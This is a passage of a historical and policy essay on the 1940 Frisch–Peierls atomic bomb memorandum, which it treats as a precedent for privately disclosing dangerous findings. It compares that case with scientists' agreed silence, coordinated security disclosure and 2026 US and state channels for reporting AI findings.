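# The 1940 Frisch–Peierls memorandum as a model for private disclosure of dangerous findings

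## What Frisch and Peierls wrote and how it reached the British government

The Frisch–Peierls memorandum is a short secret paper from March 1940. In it, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, told the British government that an atomic bomb was feasible. They did not publish the finding. The episode is an early and well-documented case of private disclosure, which means telling a government about a dangerous finding in confidence, before or instead of publishing it. Anyone who expects AI research to produce dangerous findings faces a similar choice, and the memorandum is a natural precedent. Whether it is a good one depends heavily on what the two men knew, how sure they were, and what the people they told did next.

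### The physics before 1940 and the new question

Almost everything Frisch and Peierls built on was public. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium struck by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Frisch and his aunt, the physicist Lise Meitner, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and published the explanation in *Nature* early in 1939. In April a Paris group around Frédéric Joliot-Curie raised the possibility, in the same journal, of a chain reaction, in which neutrons released by each split nucleus would split further nuclei. In June Hahn's assistant Siegfried Flügge discussed the explosive potential of nuclear energy in a German journal, as the historian Sabine Lee (2022) recounts in *Crucial?*. A few physicists were already trying to stop such publication.

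Most physicists still thought, with good reason, that a bomb was impracticable. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235. In a block of it, neutrons lose energy in collisions, and the uranium-238 then absorbs too many of them for the reaction to keep going. Estimates of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, were in the tons. Francis Perrin in Paris had calculated about 40 tonnes. Peierls published an improved formula in 1939, and later recalled that it also gave a mass of tons, so he had seen no relevance to a weapon. Separating out the uranium-235 looked hopeless on any useful scale. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, thought a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country.

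Around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large sample of pure uranium-235. According to the physicist Cameron Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch knew of Bohr's prediction that this was the isotope that mattered, and the two men put rough values into Peierls's formula. Peierls later remarked that any competent nuclear physicist would have reached similar answers if asked, and that he and Frisch were unusual only in asking the questions. Even allowing for modesty, his remark suggests that the idea was hard to keep secret, because someone could reveal it in a sentence or work it out without a leak.

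Their freedom to think about it was somewhat accidental. Britain classed both men as enemy aliens, which kept them off the secret radar work at Birmingham. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick writes in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) that the authorities let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive.

### The estimate and its error

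In the technical part of the memorandum, Frisch and Peierls estimated that a critical sphere of pure uranium-235 would have a radius of 2.1 centimetres, making it about the size of a golf ball, and a mass of 600 grams. In the plain-language part they rounded the mass to "about one pound". Physicists now put the critical mass of a bare sphere at about 46 kilograms, more than seventy times the memorandum's estimate.

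The main error was in the fission cross section, which expresses as an area how likely a passing neutron is to split a nucleus. Frisch and Peierls took it to be 10 barns (a barn is a unit of area used in nuclear physics), but the best modern value is about 1.2. Nobody had measured it for pure uranium-235 because nobody had a sample, so they argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission. Mark Chadwick suspects they were influenced by a Paris measurement that counted all collisions in natural uranium, including those that caused no fission. Overestimating the cross section makes neutrons appear to travel a shorter distance before splitting a nucleus, so a smaller sphere seems able to keep enough of them inside. The error is greater for the sphere's mass, which rises with the cube of its radius. Correcting the cross section alone would have raised their estimate of the critical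 mass to roughly 350 kilograms. The true figure is lower, partly because of scattering, in which neutrons bounce off nuclei and stay in the material longer. Frisch and Peierls ignored scattering, which partly offset their first error.

Historians of physics disagree about how forgivable this was. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that the choice of 10 barns was not unreasonable at the time. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) contends that Frisch ignored a scattering cross section that was already known and invented a fission cross section twenty times the known one. In a 1967 interview, Frisch called his own figure "vastly optimistic". Mark Chadwick finds it strange that the pair seem to have missed a measurement by Merle Tuve in Washington, since it appeared in a paper by Bohr and John Wheeler that they knew.

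But Tuve's result was also wrong, in the opposite direction. It implied a cross section for uranium-235 of about 0.4 barns, a third of the modern value. Luck played some part, because if Frisch and Peierls had put his figure into their formula, they would have calculated a critical mass of more than nine tonnes and might well have gone back to other work.

Reed's fuller study, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), calls the critical mass estimate far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound. That seems right given the document's purpose, because what mattered to a government was that a bomb needed kilograms of material rather than tons, and the corrected figure of 46 kilograms did not change that. The correction meant that a bomb would take longer to build and cost much more, but a large industrial state could still make one.

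### The memorandum as a piece of disclosure

Frisch and Peierls wrote the memorandum in two parts, one that an official could follow without any physics and one that a physicist could check. The first, a three-page summary in plain language, is titled "Memorandum on the Properties of a Radioactive 'Super-bomb'". The second is a technical appendix of about seven pages, whose longer title begins "On the Construction of a 'Super-bomb'" and names a chain reaction in uranium as the basis. Sources differ on the titles and the order of the parts. Atomic Archive's online copy, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, has the technical title above the plain-language part, and Lee puts the scientific part first. This report follows the order given by Reed, who warns that many reprints contain errors.

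Frisch and Peierls began by stating that a bomb of this type would release about as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite, that the blast would probably destroy the centre of a big city, and that wind would carry lethal radioactivity for miles. They said they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value, but they made five numbered points about it, including that no structure could resist the weapon and that no existing shelter would work on a large scale.

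Frisch and Peierls were candid about their uncertainty up to a point. They noted that no direct experiment supported them, since nobody had built such a bomb, but that most of their premises were well established. They wrote that the only uncertainty concerned the critical size. They were "fairly confident" that it was a pound or so, though this figure rested on theoretical ideas that nobody had positively confirmed, and they warned that the technical difficulties would grow if the real value were appreciably larger. They had thus identified the estimate that turned out to be wrong and the consequence of setting it too low. But they gave no range, and a reader would hardly have guessed from "fairly confident" that the number might be off by a factor of seventy.

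Frisch and Peierls explained why they wanted secrecy. They had no information that anyone else had had the same idea, but since all the theoretical data were in print, they thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was already developing the weapon. It was also quite possible that nobody there had yet seen what separating the isotopes would allow, and in that case a rumour "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". Secrecy could therefore protect only the connection between facts that were already public. The American Physical Society's *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* points out that even Peierls's 1939 critical-mass theory was in the open literature when war broke out.

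They also told the government how it might find out which of the two possibilities was true. A separation plant could be too small to attract attention, so they suggested looking at uranium mining under German control, mainly in Czechoslovakia, and at recent German purchases of uranium abroad. They also suggested watching Klaus Clusius, a Munich professor who had invented what they considered the best method of separating isotopes, because his whereabouts and status might give an important clue.

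Later readers tend to remember the passage on civilians. Frisch and Peierls wrote that drifting radioactivity would probably make any use of the bomb kill civilians in large numbers, which might make it "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". Yet two points later they urged Britain to start production "as soon and as rapidly as possible". They argued that if Germany had the bomb or was going to have it, the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb, so Britain should make one even if it never meant to attack with it. Strategists would later call this deterrence. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so a government that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late.

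That argument depends on the assumption that Germany had the weapon or would get it. Frisch and Peierls stated this assumption openly but had no evidence for it. They recommended building the bomb in case Germany was already developing one, and asked for secrecy in case Germany had not yet thought of it. Preparing for both possibilities was reasonable under wartime uncertainty, but it made the memorandum a proposal to build the bomb as well as a warning about it.

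Frisch and Peierls also made more modest proposals. They wanted immediate steps to separate at least a small amount of uranium-235, which would settle the critical size, and in the meantime other experiments that could support their conclusions if the results were positive. They also proposed detection squads with measuring instruments and shielded vehicles to find the edges of a contaminated area and keep people out. They asked for biological research into how much radiation a person could safely take, because nobody knew the limit accurately enough.

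### From Birmingham to the MAUD Committee

Peierls typed the paper himself because its contents were so sensitive, and made a single carbon copy. Neither he nor Frisch had access to ministers, so they took it to their head of department, the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant. Oliphant questioned them at length, then wrote a covering letter saying that the idea "must be taken rather seriously", if only to make sure that the enemy was not already making such a bomb. He suggested that a small committee look into it. By 19 March 1940, Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's Committee on the Scientific Survey of Air Warfare, had the papers.

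In 1939, when colleagues raised the danger of German access to uranium, Tizard put the odds against a workable bomb at 100,000 to 1. Lee records that Tizard told the War Cabinet that the probability of "anything of real military significance" was very low. He still passed the memorandum on to George P. Thomson of Imperial College London. Thomson's team had tried and failed to start a chain reaction in natural uranium, and he had concluded that the subject was not worth pursuing in wartime. The memorandum gave him a reason to reconsider because it concerned separated uranium-235 rather than natural uranium.

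On 10 April, about three weeks after the papers reached Tizard, Thomson, Oliphant, John Cockcroft and Philip Moon met at the Royal Society in London. This was the first meeting of what became the MAUD Committee, the secret British committee that examined in 1940–41 whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The name comes from a garbled reference in a telegram to Bohr's housekeeper, Maud Ray, and is not an acronym. Some accounts, including *The atomic bomb* (2026), date the committee to the middle of 1940, probably because it came under the Ministry of Aircraft Production that June. The group also heard from a French intelligence officer about German interest in heavy water, a material useful in reactors. Officials then moved to secure stocks of uranium oxide and asked the intelligence agencies to find out what German nuclear scientists were doing, much as Frisch and Peierls had hoped.

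Security rules barred Frisch and Peierls, as refugees, from joining the committee. The University of Birmingham's *Rudolf Peierls* adds that, as "enemy aliens", they could not see their own memorandum again once officials had classified it top secret. This excluded the people best able to explain the estimate and find any errors in it. Thomson got around the restriction by making them consultants, according to Reed, and in September 1940 both became members of a technical subcommittee.

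James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and a member of the committee, caught the error. He remembered Tuve's measurement and saw that 10 barns was far too high. He also suspected that Tuve's value was too low, since it was well below the size of the nucleus, and in 1940–41 he set up a programme at Liverpool, with Frisch, to measure the cross sections properly. Other groups worked at Birmingham, Cambridge and Oxford, at first with the universities' own money. The government thus acted, though slowly, on the request for decisive experiments. By 1941 American measurements on a microscopic sample of uranium-235 had lowered the estimated cross section and raised the estimated critical mass to about eight kilograms, still well below the modern value.

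In July 1941 the committee produced two reports, one on uranium for a bomb and one on uranium as a source of power. Its members wrote that they had begun with more scepticism than belief, but they now judged the bomb "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war". They estimated that it would need about 25 pounds of active material, a separation plant costing around £5 million, and perhaps as little as two years. Within weeks Winston Churchill approved a programme. According to Lee, he was the first national leader to do so. The government ran it under the cover name Tube Alloys.

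### How much the memorandum mattered

Historians differ most over the American side. The United States already had an official uranium committee, which President Roosevelt had set up in October 1939 after an approach from émigré scientists that included a letter signed by Albert Einstein, but it had moved slowly. When the MAUD findings reached Washington in 1941, the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, locked them in his safe. Oliphant, who thought official secrecy was getting in the way, discovered this when he flew over that August, ostensibly to discuss radar, and decided on his own to brief the Americans. In September, eighteen months after Frisch and Peierls had handed over the memorandum, he showed it to its most consequential reader abroad, the physicist Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, and passed on details of the MAUD work. Lee notes that Oliphant explained he was doing so "as an individual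 and without any official status".

American envoys visited Britain in October 1941, and James Chadwick told them there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction if they could obtain pure uranium-235. Mark Chadwick credits the MAUD reports and parallel studies by the US National Academy of Sciences with helping to launch the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb. He also cites James Conant, a senior American science administrator, who gave weight to both the British conclusions and Ernest Lawrence's proposal to use plutonium. In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to combine their countries' efforts, and Frisch and Peierls both later worked at Los Alamos.

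Reed considers the memorandum just as influential on wartime nuclear history as Einstein's letter, and much broader in scope. The official history of the Manhattan Project called the British technical contribution "practically nil", but that judgement concerned Britain's part in the whole project and hardly addresses what started it. Lee rejects both the American dismissal and the British habit of claiming to have invented the bomb. She thinks the memorandum gave Britain more influence in its dealings with Washington, but that the United States would have built a weapon before Germany with or without British support. Margaret Gowing, the historian of Britain's atomic project, held that the MAUD work saved the Americans some months, and that a few months can change history.

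These views can be reconciled because they concern different questions. The memorandum's effect in Britain is hard to dispute, since Thomson had almost given up, and within weeks of reading it he was chairing a new committee. In the United States, the question is how much it sped up the project, and a gain of months is a plausible estimate that nobody can check. That was still a large effect for a paper of about ten pages, and an odd one given that Frisch and Peierls had doubted Britain could decently use the weapon. They had hoped Britain would hold it as a counter-threat, but within three and a half years the project was mostly American, and they had no control over its direction and Britain had little.

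## Private disclosure compared with other ways of withholding a finding

Physicists in the 1930s tried several ways of keeping nuclear findings from people who might misuse them, and most differed from what Frisch and Peierls did. Private disclosure in the strict sense means that a finder judges a finding to be an information hazard, takes it to a receiver with the power to act, asks the receiver to keep it secret, and proposes something for the receiver to do. "Information hazard" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk of harm from the spread of true information.

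The memorandum has all five parts. The proposed action is the easiest to overlook, but without it Tizard could have fully met the request by filing the paper away and doing nothing more.

Nonlinear, a group that starts projects meant to benefit the long-term future, summarises a rule of thumb for judging the hazard of a finding by its potency (how large an effect the information could have) and counterfactual rarity (how few others have it or soon will). Under this rule, a finder should control the information itself if it is potent and rare, but control what people do with it if it is potent and others will soon have it anyway. Frisch and Peierls were sure their finding was potent but could only guess how rare it was, so they hedged.

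*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how other fields handle dangerous research, also argues for caution under that kind of doubt, because a finder who stays quiet can still publish later, but nobody can take back a publication. This is a good reason not to publish, but a weaker reason to disclose privately, since a finder cannot take a secret back from a government either.

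The finder must also be able to choose whether to keep the finding secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as Wasil and colleagues explain, information about nuclear production was "born secret", or classified by default. A physicist in America who repeated the Frisch–Peierls calculation in 1947 would have had no say in whether it was secret.

### Silence agreed among scientists

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew of an element that could sustain one. Two years later, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and found the idea of secrecy alien.

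The discovery of fission gave Szilard a better case for secrecy. In January 1939 he sent word to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that the work ought to be secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

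On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. No cable came for weeks, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's circle made a serious attempt at secrecy only after that. In a telegram of 31 March, they proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support. Bohr doubted that the plan could work but went along with it.

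Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, and they expected copies to reach Germany anyway. An American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had beaten them to the discovery, so the secret already seemed to be out. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth gives a letter in the *Physical Review* as the apparent reason for the refusal. But in the cable Weart quotes, the French complained about the news release.

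Columbia gave up for a mistaken reason too. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois the results under a promise of secrecy. When Rabi discovered that the physicist knew them, he concluded that they had leaked.

On 22 April *Nature* published the Paris group's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. Weart credits this paper with prompting scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office.

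Szilard's idea succeeded a year later, when the war had changed minds. The US government still would not act, and in April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began writing to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. With France collapsing, the editors agreed. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled American publication on fission, though it let through papers it thought harmless. APS News (2024) describes a folder of letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to release the withheld work.

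That spring Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, had already asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and was therefore suitable for a reactor. German scientists later measured the same quantity incorrectly and abandoned carbon for deuterium, the rare form of hydrogen in heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is conjecture, but it is about as good a case for withholding a single number as any from the period.

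Agreed silence differs from private disclosure mainly in that the scientists tell no one outside their group. It needs the cooperation of nearly everyone who could make the finding, and in 1939 one refusal was enough to make it fail. Frisch and Peierls needed only one official to listen. But agreed silence avoids the risk that telling an official will start a weapons programme.

### A secret patent and a letter to the president

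Szilard had earlier tried to control the chain reaction through a patent. He applied for it in the 1930s, assigned it to the British Admiralty, and persuaded the government to keep it secret by warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. Some British physicists suspected he was after money.

Szilard's secret patent was much like a private disclosure, with a finder, a hazard and an official receiver, but it gave the Admiralty nothing to do except hold the document. A patent gives its owner legal rights over an invention, and those would hardly have hindered a hostile government. The invention also did not work yet. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he had failed to find a suitable element. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cabled to reinstate it.

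The letter that Albert Einstein signed to President Roosevelt in August 1939 was addressed to a specific person and proposed a course of action, but it was not an attempt to keep a finding secret. It began as a plan by Szilard and his fellow émigré Eugene Wigner to warn Belgium against selling Germany uranium from the Congo. They thought of Einstein because he knew the Belgian queen. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, advised them to go to Roosevelt instead. Szilard drafted the letter, but Sachs did not deliver it until October.

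By then the Paris and Columbia groups had published the main experiments, and the letter asked for official contact, faster research and a secure supply of uranium. But Szilard's optimism that summer came from his own unpublished calculations on graphite and uranium, and he later pressed the committee formed in response to the letter to do something about secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra for giving up publications that would have established their reputations.

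The physicists had tried the US Navy first. In March 1939 Fermi spoke about uranium to a naval committee with his usual caution. The only result was that a Navy adviser telephoned a physicist in Washington to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July the same adviser told Szilard that the Navy could hardly fund such research but would like to hear of any results. Having an official recipient was clearly not enough. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum made more progress in a few weeks, and a likely reason is that it gave officials a specific weight of material and a specific experiment to fund.

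### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Someone who finds a flaw in software usually wants to publish it eventually. In coordinated disclosure, they first tell those who can fix the flaw and publish later. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. He told the main software makers in confidence and waited while they prepared fixes to release on the same day. He planned to explain the details a month after the release, but other researchers worked them out within two weeks.

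In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can repair it, often a company, and keeps it secret for a limited time. Biologists have borrowed the approach. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who discovered a new and highly lethal nerve toxin, left its genetic sequence out of their first paper, and shared the sequence with colleagues who could develop an antitoxin.

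All of this depends on a fix being possible. Frisch and Peierls had no fix to wait for, so they had no natural date for publication.

### Flerov and the missing papers

Withholding findings can itself give information away, and the standard example comes from the Soviet Union. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any neutron striking them. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses and found none, and almost nothing else on fission. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin. The letter's effect is uncertain, because Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the bomb.

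A secret that outsiders can detect still counts as private disclosure, because the definition includes a request for secrecy but not the success of that request. Flerov's inference does matter, though, for what the request should cover. Nonlinear's summary warns that suppressing information can signal its importance, and adds a comment from its compiler, Corey Wood, that this problem is unlikely when someone controls the information from the start. The memorandum fits that condition because no outsider knew it existed and so none could notice its absence, whereas Breit's censorship removed a whole literature that people were used to reading.

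A finder who has published steadily on a subject and then stops is closer to Breit's position than to Frisch's. AI companies are somewhat better placed because most already withhold a good deal. Wasil and colleagues note that OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's architecture or training in 2023. Outsiders are unlikely to notice if a company like that withholds one more result.

### Channels for a dangerous AI finding in 2026

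Frisch and Peierls had to rely on Oliphant's contacts. Someone with a dangerous AI finding now has several official channels, but governments designed nearly all of them for models or accidents.

The main US channel comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Because the framework covers only models, a researcher who has an idea but no model cannot use it.

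The details of the White House framework for testing AI models are still largely unknown. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had not released it. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

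Sources disagree about whether the framework is really voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government let Anthropic restore access on 1 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a few US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Just Security argues that a compulsory scheme would need a legal basis that the order does not invoke. Both can be right, since a company may be legally free to refuse and still comply.

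The same order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find and validate software flaws and coordinate repairs with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse, which is also voluntary, comes closer to handling a finding itself, but only if the finding is a software flaw. The Congressional Research Service also points out that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems makes those systems a target for attackers, a risk for anyone who receives secrets.

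Two state laws compel reports. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Members of the public can also report incidents, under a provision that Counsel Stack reproduces. The office can pass reports on to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that most of the incidents the law defines involve actual harm, such as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. A discovery that could cause harm next year would not normally qualify.

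A less conspicuous provision of SB 53 comes closer to private disclosure. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers can submit them in confidence and before anything has gone wrong. But the summaries cover risk from the company's own models, and the provision gives outside researchers no role.

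New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the deadline as 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that developers must report and members of the public may. The law covers incidents but, again, not research ideas.

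*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) comes closest to proposing a permanent version of what Frisch and Peierls improvised. Dual-use capabilities are abilities of an AI model that could serve attack or defence, such as finding flaws in critical infrastructure. After interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that finders, including independent researchers, report such capabilities to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and, before the public heard of them, pass serious ones to "defenders" (agencies, companies and others able to respond). Some reporting would be compulsory and some voluntary. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that the plan gives defenders extra time only if hostile actors either do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it.

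Governments have since adopted narrower measures. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen a compulsory reporting system that President Biden had set up by executive order in 2023, but President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. The 2026 clearinghouse does some of what the proposed coordinator would do, but it deals with software flaws and reporting to it is voluntary. Even the full proposal deals with what models can do. A person with a dangerous idea but no model that demonstrates it would still need a well-connected contact, as Frisch and Peierls had in Oliphant.

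## The argument from 1940 to AI, premise by premise

People who debate how to handle AI findings seldom mention the memorandum, and the most direct recent comparison concerns quantum computers. In spring 2026 Google researchers announced a way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption with fewer resources, but withheld the method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* (April 2026) that he had thought of Frisch and Peierls. He then got "strong pushback" from the cryptography and security experts he most respects. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question, and that "the answer is that you publish". They added that if publication terrified people who still relied on vulnerable systems, perhaps that was what needed to happen.

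He had already made the comparison in December 2025, when he cited the memorandum in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* to warn that people who estimate how large a quantum computer must be to break real encryption would at some point stop publishing their estimates, and might already have stopped. Neither that post nor the later one is about AI.

The closest thing in the AI literature is the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), written for people working on AI and other technologies that could transform the world. Ord cites the memorandum as a case of scientists turning to secrecy, but does not recommend it as a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) comes nearer to a recommendation, since it treats the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. However, its example of secrecy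 among scientists is Szilard's campaign, not the memorandum.

Nuclear comparisons in general are common, and so are complaints about them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has uses across the whole economy while a bomb is only a weapon, that software is hard to detect, that private groups do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that many of these works do not need a close resemblance, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. That is a good reason to study the memorandum. Copying it is another matter, and would require at least five things to be true:

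1. The finding is sound enough to act on, although few people can check it.
2. Publication would help an adversary who does not have the finding.
3. The secret will hold for long enough to matter.
4. The government can reduce the danger.
5. The government will use the finding as the finder intends.

### Acting on a finding that few people can check

Frisch and Peierls got the critical mass badly wrong, but they were right that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium rather than tons, which was what the government needed to know. Secret review also caught some errors, including the bad cross section, but it greatly underestimated the cost. Ord calculates that the American plants for separating uranium-235 cost more than 40 times the MAUD Committee's estimate, and that each bomb cost about 70 times what the committee had estimated. Costs were higher partly because the Americans used five or six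 times as much uranium per bomb as the committee had expected.

Secrecy makes errors harder to find because fewer people look for them. Private disclosure also creates a selection problem. Francis Perrin published his reassuring estimate that a critical mass would weigh tons, while Frisch and Peierls took their alarming estimate of a pound to the government. If finders take only alarming results to officials, those officials will receive a disproportionate number of overestimates of the danger, even from honest and competent people.

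Ord's study gives a later example of what a closed group can miss. In 1954 American weapons scientists assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in a new hydrogen bomb would add nothing to the explosion. It added more than the other form, and the Castle Bravo test released three times the predicted energy.

The best answer to all this is that Frisch and Peierls wanted the government to separate a little uranium-235 and measure it, rather than take their number on trust. If the whole idea had been wrong, Britain would have lost some laboratory time. A private disclosure can be useful despite a good deal of error if it comes with a test that takes few resources.

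Some AI findings are easier to check than the memorandum was. A company can verify a formal proof by computer, or try an attack on a copy of the target system, without telling anyone outside. But a researcher who argues on theoretical grounds that a new training method would produce a dangerous model is in roughly the same position as Frisch and Peierls, who had a calculation but no sample to test. The researcher may have to build the dangerous model to test the claim.

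### What German physicists knew

*The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) recounts that Frisch and Peierls wanted no word of the idea to reach the physicists who remained under Hitler. German officials had already held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April 1939, and a War Office project followed at once. By July 1940, according to Ord, German scientists had worked out that plutonium, a new element that a reactor could produce, might fuel a bomb. In April 1942 they showed that a trial reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did.

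They seem to have lacked the memorandum's central idea, which was that a uranium-235 bomb would work with fast neutrons. Most people who thought about such a bomb assumed that it would use slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more readily, but a slow-neutron bomb would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split. Ord finds that the American programme overlooked the fast-neutron idea for two years, until the British explained it, and that the German programme probably never considered it. Only the Soviet team definitely reached the same conclusion as Frisch and Peierls.

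That may overstate what secrecy achieved. A German army report of February 1942 put the material needed for a bomb at between 10 and 100 kilograms, a range that includes the correct figure. Some German officials therefore had a usable estimate less than two years after the memorandum. They still decided against a large bomb programme that year because they did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war.

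Other causes probably mattered more to the German failure. About half of the German nuclear physicists cited before 1933 had emigrated. Those who stayed depended on heavy water because of their mistake about graphite, and the Allies kept sabotaging the supply. Ord points out that Soviet scientists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed. This weakens Weart's suggestion that publishing Fermi's graphite figure might have changed the war.

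Still, a paper by Frisch and Peierls would have been hard to miss. Frisch had helped to explain fission, and the paper would have reported that a pound of uranium could destroy the centre of a city. In the spring of 1940 Germany had a nuclear project, access to uranium, a strong chemical industry and the inventor of the separation method that Frisch and Peierls proposed. It lacked a reason to think that the job was small enough to finish during the war. Even the memorandum's error would have helped to persuade officials, because it made the bomb look easier to build than it was.

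Publishing the calculation could have done enormous harm. By that summer Germany controlled much of Europe, and there would have been no counter-threat to deter it from using a bomb and no effective shelters. Ord considers the danger serious even with hindsight, and notes that Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Keeping the calculation out of the journals did very little harm to science by comparison, so publication would have been a terrible decision even if it had raised the chance of a German bomb by only one or two per cent.

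The case against publishing in 1940 is very strong, although nobody can show that secrecy changed the outcome. It depends on there being one main enemy, who probably lacked the finding and could have used it. AI companies and governments face several rivals at once, and one may already know a finding that another lacks and could use. Aaronson allows for this in his reasoning about quantum attacks. When a commenter on his December post asked why anyone able to build a quantum computer would need help using it, he replied that companies will rent these machines to customers and may be unable to recognise a disguised attack. Withholding the best methods would at least keep them from unsophisticated hackers, but it would do much less against a state with its own experts.

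### How long the secret held

Germany picked up signs of the American project, and by Ord's account these sped up German work slightly, but there is no evidence that Germany learned what was in the memorandum. The Soviet Union learned far more. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister with access to secret files, passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, about two months after the committee finished it and at roughly the same time as American scientists learned of the work.

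Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist whom Peierls recruited to the British project in 1941, did more damage by passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1944 he went with the British team to Los Alamos, where he obtained detailed designs of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. When the British authorities exposed Fuchs in 1950, Peierls came under suspicion too.

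Cairncross and Fuchs obtained the secret after the government acted on it, not from Birmingham in March 1940. Cairncross could copy a summary because the government had commissioned a report, and Fuchs had access because it had started a project that needed physicists. The disclosure led to both the report and the project, and each gave spies more to steal and more people to recruit. A finder therefore needs to consider more than whether officials can keep a document safe, because if they act on the finding, hundreds or thousands of people may soon have to know about it.

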